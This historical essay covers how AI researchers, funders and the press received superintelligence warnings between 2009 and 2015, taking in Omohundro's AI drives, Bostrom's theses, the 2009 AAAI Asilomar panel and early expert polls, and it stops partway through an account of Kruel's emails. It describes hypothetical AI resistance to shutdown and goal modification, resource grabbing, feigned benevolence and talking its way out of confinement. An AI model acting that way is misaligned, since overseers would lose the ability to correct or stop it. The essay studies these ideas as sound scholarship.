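# How AI researchers, funders and the press received warnings about superintelligence, 2009–2015

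## What was the warning about superintelligence, and who was giving it by 2013?

A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. No machine came near this in 2013, but by then a small group of philosophers, programmers and donors had spent more than a decade arguing that superintelligence was possible, dangerous by default and worth preparing for immediately. Most AI researchers who publicly discussed this warning dismissed it, but a minority took it seriously. Between 2009 and 2015, the dispute spread from specialist meetings to popular books, newspapers and donors' funding decisions.

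The dispute has its own vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work, while a "narrow" system does one job, such as playing chess. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This is a much higher threshold than a catastrophe, which *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) defines as ten million deaths or more. An intelligence explosion is a conjectured rapid chain of self-improvement by machines able to design better machines. "The singularity" is the popular name for the moment when machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to foresee. Both hopeful and fearful writers used the term, which hurt its standing among scholars. The philosopher Vincent Müller, who edited the papers of a 2012 Oxford conference on the subject, noted in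 *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014) that none of his contributors used the word for the future of AI, and he thought it "pretty much discredited in academic circles".

### The argument

Stripped to its premises, the warning runs like this:

1. People can build machines as intelligent as themselves, and after that machines more intelligent.
2. Such machines will pursue goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gain resources and to prevent its own shutdown.
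4. Human values are hard to specify, so a machine's goals will probably differ from what people want.
5. Unless somebody solves that problem beforehand, the outcome will therefore be bad for people, and perhaps fatal.

The argument that an AI's goals could make it dangerous owes most to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He had ten minutes to explain this at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Another speaker there, on the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro took up the suggestion in his talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and said that even a chess robot could do harm.

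Suppose the robot scores outcomes with a utility function and always takes the action with the highest expected score. The function gives one point for each chess game the robot wins. If the robot predicts 1,000 more wins if it keeps running and none if its owner unplugs it, and puts the chance of unplugging at 10 per cent, its expected score is 900. An action that cuts the chance to 1 per cent raises the expected score to 990, and the function gives no weight to the owner's wishes or life that could offset the 90-point gain. The robot would also have reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its chess, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) therefore argues that the harmless goal motivates "breaking into computers and robbing banks". The robot would also resist an owner who tried to make it care about draughts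 too, because it would then play less chess.

No real chess program has ever behaved this way, because its calculations cover only the board. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises this objection. The calculations of Omohundro's robot, however, also cover the room, the plug and the robot itself. His argument is about systems much more general than any that existed when he gave the talk.

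Omohundro used an argument from economics to explain why a machine would act to maximize its expected score. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where they began, but poorer. People live with such inconsistent preferences, but he argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite its own code would have an incentive to remove them, and in the limit would act like the rational agent of economics textbooks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was more guarded on a closely related point. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs.

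Bostrom's paper is the most careful statement of the middle of the argument from before 2013. It contains two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which does not determine the ends themselves. A very intelligent machine could have the final goal of calculating the decimals of pi or making paperclips. The thesis concerns logical possibility, not likelihood, though Bostrom added that a machine with such a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

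His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is a more general form of Omohundro's point: survival, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources are useful for nearly any purpose. Bostrom disliked calling these "drives", observing that most people have good reason to file a tax return but nobody calls that a drive. A modest goal does not make a machine safe. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32, as long as checking sacrificed nothing it valued. Bostrom also limited the thesis in a way that popular versions tended to leave out. An agent that cannot expand easily, or that has rivals of similar power, may find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile, so the argument is strongest for a machine already far ahead of everybody else.

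Another difficulty was specifying what people want. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, recall that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had asked in 1960 how anyone could be sure that the purpose put into a machine was the one people really had. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey gives the example of a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, which might alter people's brains to make them easy to please. Programming a machine with today's morality and freezing it there would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also explained that later correction might fail because a machine would normally protect the goals it started with, good or bad, just as Gandhi would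 refuse a pill that made him want to kill. An unsafe machine might even imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

An AI could do this harm without malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the best-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who developed much of the argument. In it, the AI neither hates nor loves its victims, but they are "made out of atoms" that it could use for something else.

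How fast this would happen was a separate question. Yudkowsky and his co-authors wrote that progress speeds up because each improvement in AI makes the next easier to find, but slows down because the easiest improvements are found first. They guessed that the outcome would be fast, partly because there might be a glut of hardware by the time somebody wrote the right software, but they admitted that the rate was hard to estimate. The warning can hold even if that guess is wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a slower route in which people hand over one decision after another to machines that do the work better, until taking the decisions back is no longer practical.

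### Where it came from

The fear that machines will surpass humans is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of the early ideas, begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race. It also includes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

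I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism behind the warning in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, Good wrote, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* omits it, even though MIRI exists because of the problem of controlling such machines.

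Good was hopeful in 1965. His paper, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. He thought one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, as did many others, and later researchers had these failures in mind when they heard new forecasts. By 1970 he was more worried. Muehlhauser quotes him explaining why people could not count on cutting the power: the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the safeguards and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980.

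Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, "the singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction among the possible results and thought confinement hopeless. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly would, over the years, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the person free. He also thought laws would not help, because every advance in automation brought such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

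Seven years later, a rather different version of the warning reached a large magazine audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned about intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He feared all three technologies because their products could copy themselves, and he wrote that one bot could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030, based on expected computing power, and he proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up certain lines of research altogether. He said little about a mismatch between a machine's goals and its makers' goals, which is central to the later warning.

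Joy dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who drew the opposite conclusion from much the same forecasts. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that the technologies were inevitable and that the sensible response was ethical guidelines and oversight. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, made him the best-known prophet of the singularity. In it he set the date at 2045 and expected people to merge with their machines, cure most diseases and live far longer. He granted that the technologies carried dangers, but argued that giving them up would only drive the work underground. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a later reconstruction of the book's reasoning, traces the date largely to an extrapolation of trends in computer hardware.

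The people who carried the warning into the 2010s rejected both Kurzweil's confidence and his method. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It was a small American charity that worked on the danger of superintelligence, ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its 2010 statement, by Yudkowsky and his colleagues, treated AI as mainly a software problem that would need new insight, so hardware trends could not be used to predict when it would arrive. Like Vinge and Kurzweil, they doubted that a ban would hold. They focused on "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals are compatible with what people want and stay that way as it rewrites itself. They also admitted to being "too small to carry out all the needed research ourselves".

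Bostrom gave the subject a base in academia as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University founded in 2005 to study very large risks and the long-term future. In 2013 he was still working on his book *Superintelligence*, which came out the next year. The documentary film-maker James Barrat reached general readers before him with the book *Our Final Invention*, published in 2013.

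### What AI could do at the time

Müller, who wanted the risk taken seriously, wrote that almost all current AI research was on specialised technology, far from any general ability, and that much of it was not even called AI. Researchers who wanted to return to the field's original goal of building a generally intelligent machine had formed their own community, with its own conferences. Omohundro gave his Memphis talk at the first of these. In December 2012 the conference was held in Oxford, and the Future of Humanity Institute added two days on the risks. About 150 people attended the main meeting, and most of them stayed for the discussion of the risks, for which Müller and his colleagues had received 39 papers and accepted 11. So the people most receptive to the warning were those who believed AGI was within reach, and they were a fringe of their own profession.

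The AI systems in the news were impressive but narrow. In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, beat the two most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* In the same match, it gave Toronto as an answer in the category "U.S. Cities". Neither Watson nor Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, could do the other's task. In October 2011 Apple added Siri, a voice assistant, to its phones. Siri could set an alarm or look up the weather, but it struggled with requests much more complicated than that.

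Deep learning was just beginning to work. The method trains networks of many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples, instead of relying on hand-written rules. In 2012 groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that such networks beat older methods of speech recognition. That autumn a Toronto network won ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, described a single program that had learned seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and outplayed a human expert at three of them. In hindsight these were the important results, but at the time they were advances on narrow tasks, and a researcher could follow them closely without seeing anything that resembled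 a machine with plans of its own.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote in 2010 that nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, and that they could not be confident of seeing one in the next few decades. Those giving the warning based their case on the stakes. Müller compared the risk to being on a plane, where a 3 per cent chance of a crash is reason enough to get off. The comparison works only if the chance of disaster from superintelligence really is 3 per cent and not far smaller, and in 2013 no experiment could tell the two apart. Müller worried that the work might look "more like theological speculation than like science".

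Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that when he began to speak about the chess robot, he expected people to agree that there was a problem and start designing safe systems. Instead, he wrote, videos of his older lectures show audience members standing up, red in the face and screaming.

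## What did AI researchers decide at Asilomar in 2009?

AI researchers first responded as a profession to warnings about superintelligence in 2009, after the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of 25 to consider where their work might lead. Most of the panel met for a weekend that February at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. They were sceptical that machines would escape human control on a large scale, and they suggested telling the public so. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to decide what to do about a possible danger from their own laboratories.

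### The biologists' meeting of 1975

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm to one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. One step would have put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard of the plan and telephoned Berg, urging him to avoid "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the step. There was little evidence of danger. Several million people had already received a polio vaccine, some lots of which contained SV40, and the available information suggested no change in their cancer rates.

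Two years later the worry had spread well beyond Berg's laboratory. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, at two Californian universities, had used a new enzyme to cut and splice DNA so neatly that scientists could expect to combine genes from any two organisms. Researchers who heard about this at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked laboratories everywhere to stop giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and to stop splicing DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses into DNA that could copy itself. The committee could not enforce this moratorium, but every laboratory observed it.

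About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they filed nothing until the conference was over. After three days of technical papers and some bad-tempered argument, the organisers stayed up all night drafting a statement that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. The precautions included physical barriers in the laboratory and "biological containment", the use of weakened microbes and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. The statement also postponed a few experiments. At noon on the last day the participants approved the draft, with only four or five voting against it. One of them was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped to launch the moratorium and then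 changed his mind. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and work resumed.

Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, later studied the episode to find out whether preparing for dangerous AI was unrealistically ambitious. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) attributes much of its success to money. Scientists who wanted NIH grants had to follow the guidelines, and companies followed them voluntarily. Fear also helped, because on the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what could happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody, and many participants expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Berg thought the journalists had been important because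 their presence kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everybody else had to accept. He also thought that scientists stayed engaged because the programme covered the science as well as the risks.

Grace also found weaknesses. The organisers excluded biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans. Scientists tended to believe that their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, and Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised his worry away if it had threatened his own work. The feared organisms turned out to pose almost no danger, so nobody can say how well the precautions would have worked. The case does show that eminent scientists will sometimes stop work over a risk that they consider improbable and cannot measure, but the experiments they stopped were already planned. Grace found little evidence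 that anybody at Asilomar had prepared for a danger more than fifteen years away, whereas most people working on AI risk expected the danger to be further off than that.

### Why Eric Horvitz called a panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of AAAI from 2007 to 2009. He told The New York Times, for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because technologists and other people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. Under its terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the Asilomar panel was to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control. The terms named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and the panel was to report on "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. It was also to consider whether researchers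 needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave.

The panel's 25 members were prominent in the field. They included Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University; Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, both then at Stanford; and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel could therefore say with authority what AI researchers thought about the warning, but none of the warning's best-known advocates, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, was there to respond. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on how to give machines some capacity for moral decisions, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from their field, machine ethics, had attended either.

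The members worked in three groups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of progress, control and guidelines. Milind Tambe's group studied disruptive advances that might come sooner, and David Waltz's group studied ethical and legal questions. The members talked by telephone and email for several months from mid-2008 before meeting in person.

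Sources disagree about the date of that meeting. The New York Times gave it as 25 February 2009, a Wednesday. AAAI dates it to 21–22 February in the caption to a group photograph, which names 19 of the 25 members as attendees. Campbell (2009) wrote in *Smart machines*, a *New Scientist* article, that the members had gathered for a weekend. This fits AAAI's date, since the 21st was a Saturday, and AAAI, as the organiser, was in the best position to know.

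Journalists did not attend this time. The panel presented its conclusions on 15 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena, in a one-hour session announced in the programme entry *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (IJCAI, 2009). Horvitz and Selman moderated, and six other members spoke, including Tambe and Waltz. McAllester, whose group had dealt with control, was not listed as a speaker.

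### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's two chairs, gave the fullest statement of its findings in an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel's members were enthusiastic about AI in general and expected it to do a great deal of good in medicine, transport, education and science.

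Still, they wanted some research relevant to control. They thought better methods of "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex computer systems would be valuable for reducing unexpected behavior. Verifying a system means showing in advance, ideally by mathematical proof, that its behavior will stay within certain limits. Some members also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take. Technical work could then help show how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

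The advice on publicity was less cautious. In describing the work of McAllester's group, Horvitz and Selman recorded a suggestion that scientists should tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain their own "overall comfort". Scientists should also explain how AI could improve people's lives, and redirect attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on.

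Crime was one of those problems. The group on nearer-term advances imagined malicious software that could study a person over a long period, using more and more sources of information, and then secretly do that person great harm. Campbell's article describes a smartphone version that would monitor the owner's messages, calls, diary and bank details, then impersonate the owner with little help from the thieves. Most researchers on the panel thought they could build such software themselves. "If we could do it, they could," Mitchell said of organised criminals.

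The same group wanted more work on using AI to protect privacy, on machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on handing control smoothly between a person and an automated system. Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused damage that nobody had foreseen. It had in mind systems that might one day choose medical treatments or weapons targets, or advise people who did. It also discussed machines that appear to care about their users but feel nothing.

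Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used AI for crime in this way, but they still called for research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". So the panel did not think scientists had to wait for a danger to occur before preparing for it. Its members could see how to write the malware with techniques much like their own, but none of them knew how to build a machine that redesigned itself. This helps explain why they treated the two dangers so differently, though the difference in know-how has more to do with how soon each danger might arrive than with whether it would.

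### Why 2009 was not 1975

The chairs played down the parallel with the 1975 meeting. They wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with socially responsible science and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975, but "the symbolism stops there", they wrote. In 1975 biologists urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability to alter genetic material, and some of their research was already under a moratorium. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own researchers called somewhat disappointing.

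Horvitz and Selman gave other reasons for the timing of the study. More AI systems were leaving the laboratory, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits would soon let programmers who were not AI researchers use sophisticated methods. Non-experts were also becoming more interested in radical outcomes. Some members thought the sense of urgency came from these non-experts, and the chairs cited Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film with the same title as examples.

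| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | New disease-causing organisms, which laboratories could already make | Loss of control of machines that nobody could yet build; sooner, crime and accidents involving ordinary AI |
| Urgency | High: important experiments were on hold | Low: researchers found progress slow |
| Moratorium beforehand | Yes, from July 1974 | None |
| Who raised the alarm | Leading scientists in the field | Mostly futurists, novelists and other outsiders |
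| Participants | About 150, from 13 countries | A panel of 25, most of whom attended |
| Press | 16 journalists in the room | Private meeting, public briefing five months later |
| Output | Graded safety rules; some experiments deferred | Interim report suggesting research and outreach |
| Binding force | A condition of NIH funding | None |

The biologists and the AI researchers produced different results largely because the hazards they faced were different. Berg's committee could name the experiments it wanted laboratories to stop. AI researchers in 2009 had no such experiments to name, because no project was close to producing a machine that could improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman added that physical containment had gone a long way towards dealing with the biologists' problem. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones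 but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed and had other uses.

None of this shows that the long-term danger was small. The biologists' risk was speculative too, and many of those who acted on it did not think disaster likely. But unlike the AI researchers, they faced a hazard close at hand and had respected colleagues who took it seriously. Selman recalled that the warnings about AI had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as "too alarmist". Five years later, he said, many researchers had revised that judgement. The biologists had tended to trust their own experiments, and a panel of AI researchers asked whether AI was dangerous likewise had an obvious interest in the answer. In 2009 they had no colleague like Pollack to telephone them with a warning.

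### What the newspapers made of it

Press coverage reached the public before the interim report. In late July, The New York Times ran a story by John Markoff on the front page of its Sunday edition. A picture of a robot at an electrical socket was captioned "Servant now, master later?" The story began with robots that could plug themselves in, unstoppable computer viruses and Predator drones. It then described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

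Several paragraphs further down, Markoff reported that the scientists had "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. He wrote that they thought machines were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This was the main finding that Horvitz and Selman published in August, but anyone who read only the headline and opening would have come away with nearly the opposite impression.

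Markoff's article also differed from the interim report in substance. He gave a good deal of space to job losses, which the report does not discuss. He reported agreement that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, while the chairs mentioned weapons only in passing, as an example of a high-stakes decision. He opened with a debate over limits on research, which is also missing from the report but seems to have taken place. AAAI's terms of reference had raised the question of research guidelines, and Horvitz told Markoff that some work might have to be done in a high-security laboratory. Horvitz's later summary of the panel's findings, in his slides on the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists "research guidelines" and the "relevance of containment".

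People chiefly remember Markoff's story for Horvitz's remark that something new had happened in the previous five to eight years: "Technologists are replacing religion". Horvitz said their ideas resonated in some ways with the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The comparison suits Kurzweil's hopes of far longer lives, but it fits poorly with Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, or with Omohundro's chess robot, which has nothing to do with salvation. Even if some people did believe in the singularity for quasi-religious reasons, that would not settle whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Despite the comparison, Horvitz told Markoff that computer scientists had to respond to the idea of AI systems running amok.

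Mitchell told the newspaper that he had arrived at the meeting very optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy, a pessimist, and Kurzweil, an optimist, were "far off in their predictions". The meeting made him want to be more outspoken about the issues, particularly the vast amount of data that companies and others were collecting about people's personal lives. He changed his mind about privacy, but nothing in the quotation suggests that he left Asilomar more worried about superintelligence.

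Markoff also asked Berg, by then a Nobel laureate, for comment. Berg advised scientists to talk to the public early, before the two sides became as entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. The advice was good and came from experience, but his own meeting had not spared biologists a public fight. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and attempts at legislation after 1975.

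Campbell's article appeared two days after Markoff's and gives more useful detail about the warning. The panel members had said at Pasadena that they all considered human-level AI possible in principle. Their estimates of how long it might take ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that there would be a runaway chain of self-improving machines in the foreseeable future, but they admitted it was theoretically possible. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said, "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries."

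### The dissenting chairman

McAllester disagreed with most of the panel on the subject his group had studied. Lance Fortnow (2009), a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the panel's members, recorded a conversation with McAllester in *The Singularity* a few days after Markoff's story appeared. Fortnow wrote that McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought the singularity could come within the next couple of decades and was certain it would come eventually.

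McAllester expected AI to pass two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people would be able to converse easily with computers. They would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and later computers would be fun to talk to. The second was an "AI chain reaction", his name for an intelligence explosion. He thought machines would need this chain reaction before they could do everything people can, whereas in the common picture a machine equals its makers before it starts to improve itself.

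Fortnow was unpersuaded. McAllester's case assumed that people are elaborate computers, but Fortnow believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can do, so there would never be a singularity. He gave no argument for this in the post, and several readers asked for one. The panel had agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible, so on that question Fortnow was further from the panel than McAllester was.

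The conversation shows that, despite the "overall" scepticism, one senior member, McAllester, expected an intelligence explosion, perhaps within his own working life. It does not make him an ally of Yudkowsky, since Fortnow recorded his views on whether and when such machines would come, but not on whether they would be dangerous.

The interim report mentioned none of this. Horvitz and Selman attached no minority view, and the suggestion to reassure the public appears in the passage about the group that McAllester chaired. In 1975 the biologists had handled dissent differently, at least at first. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, was alone in his working group in wanting stricter conditions for experiments with animal viruses, and the group handed out his minority report along with its own. A day later it issued a revised report that moved towards his position, and everybody signed it.

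In 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote of the panel's overall scepticism, but by 2016 Horvitz was describing its view differently. His slides mentioning containment include "differences on concerns" about the rise of superintelligence among the longer-term findings. They also include advice, absent from the interim report, to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning. Many researchers had changed their minds by then, and hindsight may have influenced what Horvitz chose to emphasise. But McAllester's remarks from 2009 support the later wording that there were differences, even if the sceptics were in the majority.

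### Did the panel give its reasons?

Supporters of the warning complained that the interim report dismissed their conclusion without giving an argument against it. This is largely right. Horvitz and Selman went straight from saying that the members had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion to saying that they were sceptical. They proposed that scientists share the rationale for their comfort but did not give it. The only writers they named in discussing radical outcomes and control were Kurzweil and the science-fiction author Isaac Asimov, whose stories feature robots with built-in laws of conduct. They did not address the argument in Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which had come out the year before.

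According to Campbell's article, most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future because no existing project seemed likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Dietterich added that much of the field was not even trying to build a general intelligence, and worked on "idiot-savants" that were good at very narrow tasks. These were sound observations about AI in 2009, and they support the claim that no explosion was imminent. They don't support the broader message that radical outcomes were unlikely, which had no time limit. At least one member of the panel thought that human-level AI could be 20 years away, and a field can start new projects in much less time than that.

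If "intelligence explosion" still needed a proper definition, as some members said, the panel had judged the likelihood of something it had not defined. Its call for more research was easier to defend than its advice to reassure the public in the meantime. In fairness, the panel had little scholarly work to rebut, because Bostrom's paper on goals and intelligence, which stated the warning more fully, was still three years away.

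The panel almost certainly never issued a final report. Markoff wrote in July 2009 that one would appear later that year, and in August the chairs noted that it had not yet been issued. Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* still contained that note when the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the report in 2012. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a reference to the newspaper story, but no later document. Horvitz carried some of the panel's questions into the One Hundred Year Study, a long-running programme that he proposed to Stanford in 2014, and a larger meeting at Asilomar agreed on a set of AI principles in 2017.

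The 2012 reprint came with two replies. Vinge's was friendly. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and computers was important, and called it the most important means of ensuring a good outcome. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, was more critical. He thought the report expressed the field's disappointment after decades without a breakthrough, and argued that one might still come fairly soon. He mentioned "deep machine learning", then a niche, among the promising lines of work. He warned that simply dismissing scenarios involving human-level machines might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions", and wrote that researchers should start by assuming such machines were plausible and ask how long people would be able to control them.

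AAAI eventually published a full report on the future of its field in March 2025. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), it came from a different presidential panel, which Francesca Rossi had chaired since summer 2024.

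## What did AI researchers say when they were polled between 2009 and 2013?

The Asilomar panel gave the opinion of 25 prominent researchers. Between 2009 and 2013, several other people put similar questions to different groups in and around the field and got less dismissive answers. Respondents typically gave even odds that machines would match people at most intellectual work by some date between 2035 and 2050. They disagreed about the danger. Most of the experts who answered a series of emails in 2011 and 2012 found human extinction implausible, while respondents to the largest poll put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent on average, though that figure depends a great deal on who replied.

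### The early polls

In the early 1970s, forty years before the warning reached the newspapers, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results. Asked how long it would take for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level, 1 per cent said ten years, 17 per cent said twenty, 19 per cent said fifty and 25 per cent said more than fifty. (These figures add up to 62 per cent, and Michie does not explain the rest in his brief account.) He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

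Participants in a 2006 poll were more doubtful. Dartmouth College held a conference that year for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that gave AI its name, and the organisers asked participants when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". The wording set a very high bar, since human intelligence has many aspects that no paid job requires.

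Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got more optimistic answers at the 2009 conference on AGI, where 21 participants filled in a paper questionnaire that was not anonymous. The participants gave even odds that a machine would pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, converse so well that a judge takes it for a person (the Turing test) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

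Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, colleagues in Oxford, ran the next poll at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. They asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Thirty-five people replied anonymously, 41 per cent of those asked, and the median year they gave for a 50 per cent chance was 2050. Müller and Bostrom call this group "a bit more guarded" than the AGI researchers of 2009, although many people belonged to both groups. With samples this small, a handful of answers could account for a gap of five or ten years between the polls. Both polls also reached only people who had chosen to attend a conference about very intelligent machines.

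### Alexander Kruel's emails

In 2011, Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers one at a time about the risks of AI, a subject they had not chosen themselves. He explained that he was not a journalist and wanted to learn how academics saw the risks. He wrote for LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded, and published the replies there. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary of the series, counts 37 experts.

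His question about dates was more precise than most. He asked when AI would match or beat people, perhaps unevenly, in programming, engineering, mathematics and science. Twenty people gave a full set of dates, and the medians were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent.

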